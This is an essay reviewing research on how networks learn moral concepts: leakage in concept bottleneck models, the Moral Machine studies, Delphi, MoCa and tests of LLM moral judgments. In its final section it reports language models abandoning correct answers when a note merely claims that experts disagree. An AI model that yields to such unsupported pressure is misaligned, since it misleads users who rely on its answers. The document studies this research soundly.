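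The bird data have two problems that a moral version would probably share. The original labels cover 312 concepts, but *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) explains that they are so noisy that researchers usually take a majority vote within each species. If most photographs of crows have the label "black wings", every crow gets it. Researchers also drop concepts found in fewer than ten species, which leaves 112. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) warns that the voting introduces new errors.

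The same voting would badly mislabel killings. If most permissible killings involved a threat, it would label all of them as involving one, including a soldier's killing of a sleeping enemy. The concept would then only duplicate the verdict. Dropping rare concepts would also remove the ones that matter in unusual cases, where concepts would help a network most.

### When a score means more than its name

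A concept score is a number such as 0.83, which can carry much more information than a yes or no. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested whether scores carry extra information by training models to grade knees using only one concept each. Predicting the grade from the concept's true value gave a typical error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models, whose scores were supposed to represent only that concept, had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. Their scores must have contained other information about the knee, an effect researchers call leakage.

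Joint training encourages leakage, because it rewards any score that improves the answer. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage also happens when g is trained only to predict the concepts. They used images of handwritten digits and two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Then they removed every four and five from the images, so that the true value of both concepts was always "no", and trained f to tell odd digits from even ones. Since those values were the same for every image, f should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. A nine looks more like a four than a zero does, so its score for "is a four" tends to be different, and f could use the difference.

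In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the right answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent facts were true, but the model had concepts for only two of the facts. They measured performance by the chance that a random "yes" case gets a higher score than a random "no" case. With the true values of the two concepts, this chance was 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so the scores labelled as those two concepts also carried almost all the information about the third fact.

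If the people who labelled the verdicts were lenient towards householders, leakage in the self-defence model could take the form of a "threat" score that also encodes whether the killer was a respectable householder. The score might be 0.97 for a householder and 0.93 otherwise, and f could use the difference to predict the verdict. The lawyer would see a high threat score in both cases and have no reason to suspect leakage.

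Margeloiu and colleagues found further evidence that a concept's score may not measure that concept. When they traced which pixels affected the score for a bird's wing pattern, they found that pixels across the whole bird did. They suspect that the tracing methods may be at fault. But the same result would be expected if the network recognised the species first and inferred the wing pattern from it, which the majority vote makes easy. A moral network that worked this way would first classify a killing as wrong and then infer from that verdict that there had been no threat.

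The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before f receives it. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), a model that does this and learns its concepts separately has no leakage by definition. That conclusion depends on how leakage is defined. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as whatever the exact scores reveal about the answer beyond what the rounded ones reveal, so rounding necessarily removes it. Mahinpei and colleagues raised a broader concern, having found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, chosen at random, can together reveal a lot about an image. Five concepts allow only 32 patterns, so they can reveal little in this way, but 112 allow more patterns than there are photographs.

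Margeloiu and colleagues prefer independent training, because an f trained only on true concepts cannot have learned a hidden code. In their experiment, the independently trained models did about as well as the true concept, with errors between 0.58 and 0.79. Forcing the scores to be uncorrelated works less well. Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict each concept from the parts of the network reserved for the others, because two quantities can be uncorrelated but still depend on each other.

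*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) disputes the assumption behind all of this, that leakage is bad. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and a model limited to them may become much less accurate. Koh and colleagues considered adding a side channel, a direct route from the case to the answer. But the side channel may carry the same information as a concept, so a person who corrects the concept can't be sure of the effect.

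This is a dilemma for moral judgement because any list of morally relevant concepts is probably incomplete. Suppose a network has only the concepts "combatant", "taking a direct part in hostilities" and "out of the fight", and is trained on verdicts that follow the 2009 Guidance. With rounded scores, it must give the same verdict on the sleeping farmer and the sleeping cook, and one of those verdicts will be wrong. Leaky scores would let it get both right by scoring the farmer slightly higher for "combatant", but its explanation would then be false. Rounded scores seem preferable wherever people rely on the explanation, because the mistakes are visible.

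The leaky version is still worth training for comparison. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that if exact scores predict the answer better than rounded ones, the list of concepts may need changing. In the example, if the leaky network predicted better, that would be a sign that the law of 1977 lacked a concept, but a person would still have to work out which one.

### Labels from language models, and factors from court judgments

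Because concept labels are expensive, researchers have used language models to produce them. A language model can propose a list of concepts, mark which ones apply to each case, or do both. Labelling the sixth concept then requires running the model on 10,000 cases and having a lawyer check 200 of them, which takes perhaps 20 hours. The check is important because the network learns the language model's version of the concept. If the language model labels cases with an unarmed attacker as involving no threat, the network will learn to do the same.

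The bottleneck design suits court cases because lawyers have already named many of the concepts. Jack Mumford, Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon have worked on such a system for the European Court of Human Rights. A trained network predicts from the text of a case which legal factors are present, and a structure written by experts derives the outcome from those factors. This structure serves as f, so only the network needs training. That training still requires judgments in which a lawyer has marked the factors, and these are scarce. Steging and colleagues avoided this problem by using artificial fair-trial cases whose facts were already given as yes or no.

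Nobody seems to have published a concept bottleneck model for moral judgement. Studies of moral concepts in language models, such as *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), look for the concepts in networks that have already been trained. A bottleneck model for self-defence would be technically simple to build, and the main obstacle is probably a lack of labels. People have recorded millions of verdicts on moral cases, but rarely whether each case involved a threat or whether the force was necessary. Decisions in the Moral Machine, an online survey about car crashes, are labelled with categories such as age and species, because its designers built the cases from them. But these categories are closer to bare facts than to concepts such as necessity.

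## The Moral Machine: categories read out of a network trained on millions of decisions

The Moral Machine is an online game in which people decide whom a driverless car should spare when it cannot spare everyone. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues published results from about 40 million decisions collected from more than 200 countries. They built the dilemmas around contrasts such as old against young but did not tell the players, so a researcher can train a network on the decisions alone and check whether it has learned the contrasts.

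Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, trained a network on these data to find what a simple theory of moral judgement was missing. They wanted a theory that a person could read. They used 12,478,340 decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

### A sum of utilities and principles

The game has 20 kinds of character, including a man, a girl, a female doctor, a criminal, a dog and a cat. In the simple model, each side of the road has a value:

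v = Σ uᵢlᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ

Here uᵢ is the utility of character i, and lᵢ is 1 if that character is on this side and 0 if not. Similarly, fₘ is 1 if principle m applies to this side, and λₘ is the weight of the principle. Agrawal and colleagues began with two principles. One lowers a side's value if the car would have to swerve to save it, and the other lowers it if the pedestrians are crossing illegally. The probability that a player saves the left side is

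P = 1 / (1 + e^−(v_left − v_right)).

The model predicts that players will split evenly when the two sides have equal values. It predicts that 73% will save the left side when that side's value is 1 higher, and 88% when it is 2 higher.

The network receives the same facts encoded as 42 numbers: 20 for the characters on each side, one for the car's path and one for the crossing signal. It has three hidden layers of 32 units and can combine the facts in any way that improves its predictions. In the simple model, by contrast, a cat adds the same amount to its side's total whoever is standing opposite.

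Agrawal and colleagues fitted each model to 80% of the data and tested it on the rest:

| Model | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Every character counts equally | 57.1% |
| One utility for humans, another for animals | 63.0% |
| A separate utility for each character | 73.2% |
| Separate utilities and two principles | 76.3% |
| Network | 77.4% |

No model could predict close to 100% of the decisions, because players disagree about the same dilemma. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), a follow-up with 15,226,477 decisions, reports that predicting the majority's choice in every dilemma would be right 80.4% of the time. The network's lead of about one point is therefore a larger share of the possible improvement than it looks.

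### A pregnant woman and a cat

To find out what the network had learned that the simple model lacked, Agrawal and colleagues compared their errors:

1. Find the dilemmas where the network's predictions are much better than the simple model's.
2. Sort these dilemmas by hand into groups that seem to have something in common.
3. Name what each group shares, and add it to the simple model as a new principle with its own weight.
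4. Refit the model, and repeat until it is about as accurate as the network.

In one of these dilemmas, the car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and it can swerve and kill a cat that is crossing legally. Most players (77.9%) saved the woman. The network predicted 79.7%, but the simple model predicted 41.1%, because both penalties fell on the woman's side and together outweighed the difference in utility between her and the cat.

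The formula for P converts these percentages into values. A prediction of 41.1% means that the model valued the woman's side at 0.36 less than the cat's, while players chose as if it were worth 1.26 more. The model was therefore short by 1.62. The same calculation works for the other four dilemmas that Agrawal and colleagues list in this group. In each, the human is crossing illegally in the car's path and the animal is crossing legally:

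| Human | Animal | Players who saved the human | Simple model | Network | Missing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant woman | Cat | 77.9% | 41.1% | 79.7% | 1.62 |
| Baby in a stroller | Cat | 82.6% | 42.5% | 80.1% | 1.86 |
| Male doctor | Dog | 68.8% | 30.7% | 70.7% | 1.60 |
| Man | Cat | 69.2% | 30.8% | 73.4% | 1.62 |
| Old woman | Cat | 67.0% | 30.6% | 62.2% | 1.53 |

A single principle worth about 1.6, applied whenever humans are on one side and animals on the other, would correct nearly all of the error in all five. The errors are similar in size partly because they were selected from among the model's worst. But the example shows how one named category can replace a list of separate corrections.

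Another group involved age. When the car was heading for a man and could swerve into a boy, 11.3% of players saved the man. The simple model predicted 41.7%, and the network 9.7%.

The simple model is compared with a network instead of with the players' actual choices because, as the follow-up explains, the choices are noisy. Suppose that each observed result y is the true rate f plus noise with variance σ². The average squared error of a model g against the data is then (f − g)² + σ², and among millions of dilemmas the largest errors will mostly be noise. A network trained on enough data averages much of this noise away.

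The simple model's largest error against the data shows how the data can mislead. A car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and could swerve into a dog and three cats. Of 649 players, 99.4% let the humans die, compared with between 11.3% and 25.5% in 44 similar dilemmas. Agrawal and colleagues call this result noise, but chance alone would move the average of 649 independent answers by only a few percentage points. A recording fault, or someone submitting the same answer hundreds of times, is more likely. The network predicted 16.8%, in line with the similar dilemmas, and was a better guide than the data. A researcher who trusted the data here might have added a principle favouring pets to the simple model.

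### Six categories and 100,000 decisions

Humans against animals and old against young were two of the six contrasts that Awad's team built into the dilemmas. The others were more lives against fewer, fit against fat, male against female, and high against low status. Adding all six to the simple model raised its accuracy from 76.3% to 77.1% in the study by Agrawal and colleagues. The network's accuracy was 77.4%, so the additions closed almost three-quarters of the gap.

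They also trained the models on smaller samples. The simple model had only 22 weights to fit, so it did well even with as few decisions as a large laboratory experiment would provide. The network, with about 3,500 weights, did worse on small samples and overtook the simple model only above roughly 100,000 decisions.

Agrawal and colleagues then gave a network the six categories as extra inputs. It was more accurate than the network without them on small samples and equally accurate on large ones.

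The categories help with small samples because the original 42 inputs do not indicate that a dog and a cat are both animals, or that a boy and a girl are both young. The network has to learn this from how players treat them. To recognise a dilemma as humans against animals, it also has to combine the inputs for all the characters on both sides. A small sample contains few of the relevant combinations, so it helps to supply the category as an input. With a large sample, the network can learn these combinations from the decisions, and the extra inputs add nothing because they are calculated from the original ones.

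In Gülçehre and Bengio's shape experiment, more than a million images did not make up for the missing labels. The Moral Machine result probably differs because a network that has learned only that dogs count for less than people already predicts better than chance, so training can improve it a little at a time.

Agrawal and colleagues infer that the original network constructs the six categories for itself once it has enough data.

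### Recovering a known design

The experiment doesn't establish this inference, though it is plausible. The network that received the categories and the one that didn't were equally accurate on large samples, which shows only that the second network didn't need to be given them. It may have a unit or a direction for "humans against animals", or it may have learned many narrower adjustments, one for dogs against doctors and another for cats against old women, which add up to the same predictions. This is again the problem of Ross's two tribes, whose ceremonies look the same with or without the word.

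The follow-up tested the network on dilemmas that were not in the training data, so its predictions were not just memorised, but the training data did include many similar dilemmas. Nobody examined the network's hidden states. It has only 96 hidden units, so it would be easy to probe, and researchers could then alter the units to see whether the predictions changed.

The study also recovered categories that were already known, so someone can check the answer, as with Bench-Capon's invented benefit. But the people who sorted the errors had access to the list of six categories, and they describe finding only two of the six by sorting errors. The other four seem to have come from the list. An analyst without it might have sorted the same dilemmas differently, for example by whether the pedestrians were breaking the law.

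The small-sample result is better evidence about whether the categories can be reused than about what the trained network had learned. Once people had named the categories, a new network could use them to reach a given accuracy from fewer decisions. But the researchers calculated the categories from the list of characters, so they transferred nothing from the trained network.

Later work with language models has also mostly compared answers. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) describes a 2025 test of 52 language models on Moral Machine dilemmas. The larger models agreed more closely with people's overall preferences, but this agreement doesn't show which categories the models used, either.

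### Criminals, children and missing signals

The follow-up went beyond the designers' list by repeating the procedure four times:

| What was added to the simple model | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.6% |
| The six categories | 76.0% |
| Further contrasts, such as doctors against other humans | 76.4% |
| Combinations of a contrast with the signal or the car's path | 76.4% |
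| Combinations of all three | 76.8% |
| (Network, for comparison) | 76.8% |

The principle of favouring humans over animals improved the model overall but made it wrong about criminals, whom players often did not save over a dog. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a new category for choices between criminals and animals. They then tested this and two other findings in preregistered experiments with 2,086 new participants. Depending on the crossing signal and the car's path, participants saved a criminal over a dog 63% to 78% of the time, compared with 79% to 91% for a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man.

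Agrawal and colleagues interpret this as dehumanisation, meaning that people exclude criminals from the protection they give other humans. The experiment confirms the pattern, but this interpretation is open to dispute because a wish to punish criminals could have the same effect. The researchers answer that the model already accounts for this wish by giving the criminal a low utility in every dilemma. But that assumes the wish to punish counts for the same amount whoever is on the other side, and assumptions of this kind had just failed for humans and animals.

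Their finding about children is closer to an intermediate moral concept. In the Moral Machine data, when a boy was crossing illegally in the car's path and an old man was on the other side, 64% of players saved the boy. When an adult man was added to each side, 52% saved the boy's side. When the boy's side was crossing legally, 88% saved it, with or without the added adults. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that players hold adults responsible for crossing illegally, because adults knowingly give up the law's protection, but excuse children who don't know better. If so, players infer responsibility from the pedestrians' ages and use it to decide how much the illegal crossing should count against them.

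The experiment on this point is hard to interpret. Agrawal and colleagues report that three of the four differences they predicted were statistically significant. But according to their supplementary table, participants saved the boy's side *more* often when an adult was with him, 71% of the time against 64%, and the other three differences are in the same direction. The table's columns may be swapped. If they aren't, the experiment contradicts the finding it was meant to confirm.

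At crossings without a signal, nobody can tell whether the pedestrians are breaking the law. When the car was heading for a woman and a man was on the other side, players treated the woman as roughly halfway between crossing legally and crossing illegally. When it was heading for a man, they treated him almost as if he were crossing illegally. In the new experiment, participants saved an adult man 14% of the time without a signal, compared with an average of 25% with one. All eight predictions about such cases held. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian, a rule meant to prevent this sort of bias.

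Comparing errors can therefore reveal patterns that nobody designed into the data, but it also complicates the simple model, whose final version has just over 200 weights. Although Agrawal and colleagues call this version entirely interpretable, it is far from what Guarini would call surveyable. The weights can also mislead when read one at a time. In dilemmas with animals, humans who cross legally get −0.653 and humans who cross illegally get +0.313, which on their own suggest that players preferred lawbreakers. These weights apparently offset a general bonus of 1.115 for crossing legally.

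An automatic search did worse. It started with over 1,500 terms, made up of the simple model's terms and combinations of them, and kept those that were statistically significant. The resulting model had 181 terms and was right 75.8% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the model with six named categories. Telling humans from animals depends on at least 20 inputs together, and the search could combine only three.

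A weighted sum may also be the wrong kind of theory, however many terms it has. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a qualitative study of decisions about who should receive a donated kidney, argues that linear models are hard to justify for moral decisions and that fixed models of this kind don't capture the justifications people reach through discussion.

### Learning a rule from four violations

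People can learn a new rule from far fewer than 100,000 examples. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) explains this by the size principle, which favours the narrowest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules* (May, 2023) gives the example of a friend who picks one of several dice, each with six to ten sides, and rolls it 12 times without getting more than five. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but the six-sided die is the most likely. It produces a particular sequence with probability (1/6)¹², compared with (1/10)¹² for the ten-sided die, so the evidence favours it over the ten-sided die by a factor of about 460.

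Rules have a similar structure. A ban on causing some harm covers fewer cases than a ban on causing it or letting it happen. If every violation a child hears about is a case of causing the harm, the narrower ban is the better guess. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that participants in the 2016 experiments needed only one example to infer that a rule covered acts alone. The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) explains that the experimenters had to include omissions among the examples to teach people that a rule also covered omissions.

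Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested whether people work out in the same way who a rule applies to. They showed 480 adults an island inhabited by two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. In one version there were 80 Hibbles and 20 Glerks, and 28 Hibbles and seven Glerks wore ribbons. Participants saw four ribbon-wearers, all Glerks, marked as breaking a rule. If the rule applied to everyone and the examples were chosen at random, the chance that all four would be Glerks would be about one in 1,500. If Glerks were the 80% majority instead, it would be about 39%.

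When the four violators came from the 20% minority, 28% of participants applied the rule to the other group, compared with 48% when the violators came from the 80% majority. The odds would justify a much larger difference, and Partington and colleagues found that people chose the wider rule more often than an unbiased statistical learner would. Most participants could also state what they had learned. In the minority version, about 70% of those who stated a rule gave one that applied only to the group they had seen breaking it, such as "Glerks cannot wear hats". Seven- and eight-year-olds also took the size of the groups into account, but five- and six-year-olds applied the rule widely in either case.

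People can draw conclusions about acts that no example covers. In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (2023), Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues told adults that mice on a farm had only two rules. Participants rated a visit to the green barn at 1.93 on a permissibility scale from 1 to 6 when the rules allowed mice to visit the red and yellow barns, and at 5.74 when the rules forbade those visits. According to *Unspoken Rules* (2018), people are less ready to assume that an unmentioned act is allowed if it might be harmful.

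Comparing four examples with 100,000 is unfair, though, because the participants already knew what a group, a rule and a ribbon were, and the theory takes concepts such as intention and cause for granted. Even the expectation that rules cover only acts may come from experience. After Ayars and Nichols taught people three rules against letting something happen, those people were more likely to interpret a new rule in the same way. The network began with random weights and had to use some of its training decisions to learn what every player already knew about cats and children. It also had a different task, predicting how a divided public would choose in millions of dilemmas. None of the rules in the human experiments was nearly as complicated as self-defence.

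May suggests that if AI systems failed to learn moral rules under the conditions in which children learn them, this might count against Nichols's theory. The Moral Machine network cannot provide such evidence, because its training included no information that anything was against a rule.

*Learning social rules* raises a different objection, that a learner can know what a rule covers without understanding its purpose. Someone who knows why a rule exists can see that it has a loophole, or that it should also cover omissions, without a labelled example. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) found that in new situations both adults and children judge by rules that would have better consequences if everyone followed them. This requires no labelled examples, but it does require knowing enough about the world to predict those consequences.

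## Delphi: moral judgement from 1.7 million labelled examples

While the Moral Machine's players all judged versions of a single dilemma, Delphi, a language model from 2021, learned from judgements of almost anything people do, from killing a bear to mowing the lawn at night. A team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built it and described it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), with a journal version following in 2025. The public sent more than four million queries to an online version of Delphi. The model is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still the clearest test of what a network can learn about morality from a very large number of labelled verdicts.

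### Where the examples came from

The training data, called the Commonsense Norm Bank, combine five older datasets:

| Source | What people had done | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Read situations from Reddit, an advice column and short stories, and written rules of thumb about them | 1,449,134 |
| Moral Stories | Written short stories, each with a moral and an immoral action | 144,000 |
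| Scruples | Chosen the less ethical of two actions | 28,296 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Marked online posts as offensive or lewd | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | Labelled everyday actions, chosen to be uncontroversial | 20,948 |

A typical rule of thumb is that it's rude to run the blender at 5am. The team split it into an action (running the blender at 5am) and two labels. One label marked the action as good, bad or up to the individual, and the other was a short phrase such as "it's rude".

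The examples far outnumber the human judgements, because the team used each judgement several times. An action from Social Chemistry appears with and without the situation that prompted it, and each version also appears as a question. The whole rule also appears as a statement to agree with, and its reverse as one to reject. If every judgement appears once in each of its forms, the Norm Bank contains about 290,000 judged actions, plus the comparisons from Scruples.

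The team took a language model with 11 billion weights, which already had a good command of English and some extra training on commonsense questions, and trained it on the Norm Bank for about 72 hours. Delphi therefore didn't have to learn from the labels what a bear or a lawn is. Agrawal and colleagues, by contrast, started with random weights for the Moral Machine.

### 92.8 per cent, and of what

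Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was right on 92.8% of new examples. Three people rated each answer, and it counted as right if most of them found it plausible. Raters accepted 82.8% of the written answers from GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, after it had seen 30 examples in its prompt, so the like-for-like gap is ten points. Jiang and colleagues also give GPT-3 a score of 60.2%, 33 points below Delphi's, but a program calculated that score by checking whether the model had picked the right class.

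These are the results, in per cent, for open questions about an action:

| Model | Right class out of three | Right after merging "good" and "up to the individual" | Answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 80.4 | 93.5 | 91.2 |
| Smaller network, same training | 80.0 | 91.5 | – |
| GPT-3, 30 examples | 49.9 | 68.9 | 83.9 |
| GPT-3, no examples | 41.7 | 52.3 | – |
| Always the commonest class | 40.6 | 66.1 | – |

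When given no examples, GPT-3 scored lower in the second column than a program that ignored the question. So in 2021, general training on text was not a substitute for training on labelled judgements, at least when the question was asked this way.

The team also trained the smaller network on between 0.1% and 100% of the data. It learned quickly from the first 0.1%, about 1,400 examples, and improved further with more data. Since 1,400 examples is a small number for so broad a subject, the language model probably already contained much of the relevant knowledge and learned from the first examples how to answer.

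The kind of example mattered more than the number. About 7% of the training data (97,000 examples) describes an action without context, such as "ignoring". A network trained only on these did worse than one trained on a random 1% of all the data (14,000 examples), which included many actions with context. The hospital-benefit cases gave a similar result.

### Bears, lawns and burning libraries

Qualifications to an action are the best place to look for intermediate concepts in Delphi, because they can reverse the verdict. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. It classified speaking loudly in a library as rude, but as okay if the library was on fire, and as rude again if the speaker had lied about the fire. The library example is a chain of exceptions like the one for provoked attacks.

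Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 such cases by hand, adding or changing the context step by step. Delphi got 88.7% right, and GPT-3 got 72.6% with 30 examples and 75.4% with three. GPT-3 tended to keep its first verdict as the context grew more complicated. For instance, both models disapproved of mowing the lawn at night, but only Delphi made an exception for someone who lives in the middle of nowhere.

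This may be because Delphi had a concept of disturbing other people and applied it to both lawns and libraries, or it may have learned many separate associations, such as that noise is acceptable in remote places. The bear cases are ambiguous in the same way. They show that the word "child" isn't enough to make Delphi excuse a killing, but the word "save" might be. GPT-3 called exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child "good", as one would expect if it gave great weight to saving a child and none to proportion. A test of Delphi's concepts would separately vary the danger to the child and the harm done to prevent it, without using the word "save".

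Delphi was wrong on about 29 of the 259 cases, and the team acknowledged that it suffered from inconsistencies and pervasive social biases.

There is some evidence that what Delphi learned was reusable. The team gave it 100 labelled examples of hateful and harmless posts, then tested it on four sets of posts, three of which were deliberately harder than the one the examples came from. Delphi scored 72.4 across the four sets on a 100-point measure that reflects both missed hate speech and false alarms. The language model it was built from, given the same 100 examples but no moral training, scored 68.7, though the two were level on the easiest set. But the Norm Bank includes 28,242 examples about offensive and lewd posts, so Delphi had already been trained on something very close to the new task. The result would be better evidence of reusable moral concepts if the team had left those examples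 out.

### Allergies, coffee and rudeness

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, objected that many of the judgements Delphi learned to make are not moral ones. Delphi answered "it's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is sound medical advice, but the drinker does nothing unethical. It answered "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee as a Mormon, which reports a religious rule. Even "should I do my homework?" can be a question about what you want, what would serve your goals or what the rules require, and only the last could be ethical.

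The objection matters even more for concepts than for verdicts. Delphi's training puts an allergic person drinking something they are allergic to, a racist joke and a theft in the same class, "bad". People distinguish these acts because they have different moral consequences. The thief owes the owner something and the person who told the joke owes someone an apology, but the drinker has wronged nobody. A network can learn the class without learning these distinctions.

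The short phrases help a little, since "it's dangerous" and "it's rude" are different complaints. But the team's automatic scoring classed about 1,000 such phrases only as positive or negative, so an answer that called the soy milk "rude" would have counted as correct.

The people who wrote Social Chemistry's rules of thumb also labelled them for legality, cultural pressure and the kind of moral concern involved, among other things, but Delphi's training used only the overall judgement. Adding the other labels would have been an easy way to teach some of the distinctions that Talat and colleagues found missing, although none of those labels is as specific as necessity or provocation.

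They also objected more broadly that labelling actions as wrong is prescriptive, whatever the model's makers intend, and that the people whose judgements it averages are not representative. Much of the source text comes from Reddit, and the annotators whose backgrounds are known were overwhelmingly white and living in the United States.

### The reply, and how far explicit rules went

In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues insist that Delphi is descriptive. It predicts what people would say about an action, and concluding from this what anyone ought to do would require further argument. They compare their method to one the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951, in which a theorist collects many people's judgements of particular cases and looks for a pattern.

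This is a fair answer to the claim that any predictive model is normative. Saying that most American annotators would call something rude doesn't tell anyone how to act. But Delphi's output was "it's rude", which a member of the public could reasonably take as a verdict. The reply also doesn't answer the objection about mixed judgements. If the aim is to predict when people will say "bad", examples about allergies belong in the data, but a model that predicts the word well may not have a concept of moral wrongness.

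Rawls's procedure also required the theorist to state the pattern as general principles and apply them to new cases. Delphi applies whatever it has learned to new cases, but its training produces a set of weights, and nobody has to state a principle.

By 1971 Rawls thought that general principles should correct people's judgements as well as summarise them, and the Delphi team agrees. The team itself made only modest use of explicit rules. The 478,000 statements to accept or reject are rules in a sense, and Delphi classified 98% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. But they were used only as more training examples, and nothing made the network derive its verdict on an action from a rule it had accepted. The team also included the data on offensive posts with the general aim of reducing racism and sexism. It described more sophisticated ways of combining rules with examples as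 an open question.

### Which features of a dilemma change the verdict

By 2023, general-purpose language models could give moral verdicts without being trained on the Norm Bank. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether such models weigh the features of a case as people do. They took 62 moral dilemmas from four cognitive science papers, collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each from members of the public, and had two experts mark five factors in every story. One factor was whether the harm was a means or a side effect. For example, a man's death is a side effect if someone diverts a runaway trolley onto another track and it kills him there, but a means if someone pushes him in front of the trolley to stop it.

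The effect of a factor is a difference between two averages:

Δ = (average share of "permissible" when the harm is a side effect) − (average share when it is a means).

If people call the first kind permissible 60% of the time and the second kind 45%, Δ is 0.15. For a model, we use its probability of answering "yes" instead of the share of people. Like the dedicated tests for legal cases, this measure uses only the model's answers.

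| Feature | Effect on people's judgements | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is a side effect | More permissible | None showed a clear preference |
| The act involves no personal force, such as pushing | More permissible | Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 agreed with people |
| The harm would have happened anyway | More permissible | ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude-v1 showed this most strongly |
| The person acting is also in danger | More permissible | ChatGPT and GPT-4 preferred acts that benefit others |

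A model could fail to weigh a factor because it doesn't recognise it, or because it recognises it but gives it no weight. When Nie and colleagues showed one of OpenAI's models a few examples and asked it to label the factors in the moral stories, it was right 70.9% of the time. If a model misreads a two-sided factor in a share e of the stories, equally often in each direction, the measured effect is only 1 − 2e times the weight it really gives the factor. With e = 0.291, a model that gave side effects the same weight as people do would show about 42% of the human effect. Part of the difference between people and models may therefore come from models failing to recognise the factor.

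The sample is also small, at 62 stories. Five factors with two values each can combine in 32 ways, so there are only about two stories per combination, and what looks like the effect of one factor may partly be the effect of another that tends to occur with it. Finding no clear preference in so few stories is weak evidence that none exists.

With answers sorted into "yes", "no" and "ambiguous", GPT-4 agreed with the public on only 41.9% of the 62 dilemmas, and Delphi on only 22.6%. But people were divided on 29 of the dilemmas, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 46.8%. The 33 clearer stories are a better test of GPT-4. If one picks at random a story that people found permissible and one that they didn't, there is a 74% chance that GPT-4 rated the first as more permissible. Delphi's low score is not surprising, since much of its training data avoided real dilemmas.

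### A stranger, then your own family

A larger study, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, March 2026), avoids the problem of overlapping factors by changing one thing at a time. It uses 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule, such as killing the leader of a gang to save its hostages, and up to three altered versions of each. One spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and the third replaced strangers with people close to the person acting, so that the hostages became "your family".

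The study tested 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-v3, and asked each question 60 times in different wordings and orders. On the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 usually kept to the rule. Altering the dilemmas made nearly all the models more willing to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that had at first kept strictly to the rules shifted about as much as the others.

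Survey answers from 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas moved in the same direction, but for different reasons:

- Family or friends at risk: people became 12.2 points more willing to break the rule.
- Vivid suffering: 10.5 points.
- Benefits spelled out: 8.3 points.

On average, the models showed the reverse order. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas also did not necessarily shift as people did. GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer as the public on 65% of the original dilemmas, while OpenHermes, an older open model, did so on only 35%. But OpenHermes matched people's shifts better on two of the three alterations.

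I would not rely much on that last comparison. If the 132 people were spread evenly over the four versions of each dilemma, about 33 answered each version. Chance alone would then move the measured shift for a single dilemma by around 12 points, which is as large as the shifts themselves. The averages over 20 dilemmas are much more reliable.

It is also not obvious that a model should change its judgement. Describing the hostages vividly adds no morally relevant fact about them, whereas making them your family arguably does, so a model with good concepts should respond more to the family tie. Sauter and Schirmer found that vividness had the larger effect when they averaged over all 22 models.

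### When experts are said to disagree

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, left the case unchanged and added a note before each question. In the note, they claimed that leading experts or a large majority favoured one of the two answers, but gave no reason. They tested nine models on 2,000 moral questions from ETHICS and 1,000 factual ones, each under 36 conditions, and collected 972,000 answers.

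On factual questions, the models abandoned a wrong answer 40.2% of the time when the strongest notes supported the right one, and abandoned a right answer 31.8% of the time when the notes supported the wrong one. On moral questions, these rates were 36.8% and 37.1%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models cannot distinguish good moral pressure from bad.

The conclusion does not follow, because the models' answers to the moral questions matched the benchmark only 50.3% of the time before any pressure. Both rates measure how often a model changes its answer when a note contradicts it. They differ only in whether the note agrees with the benchmark. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark, the two rates should be about equal.

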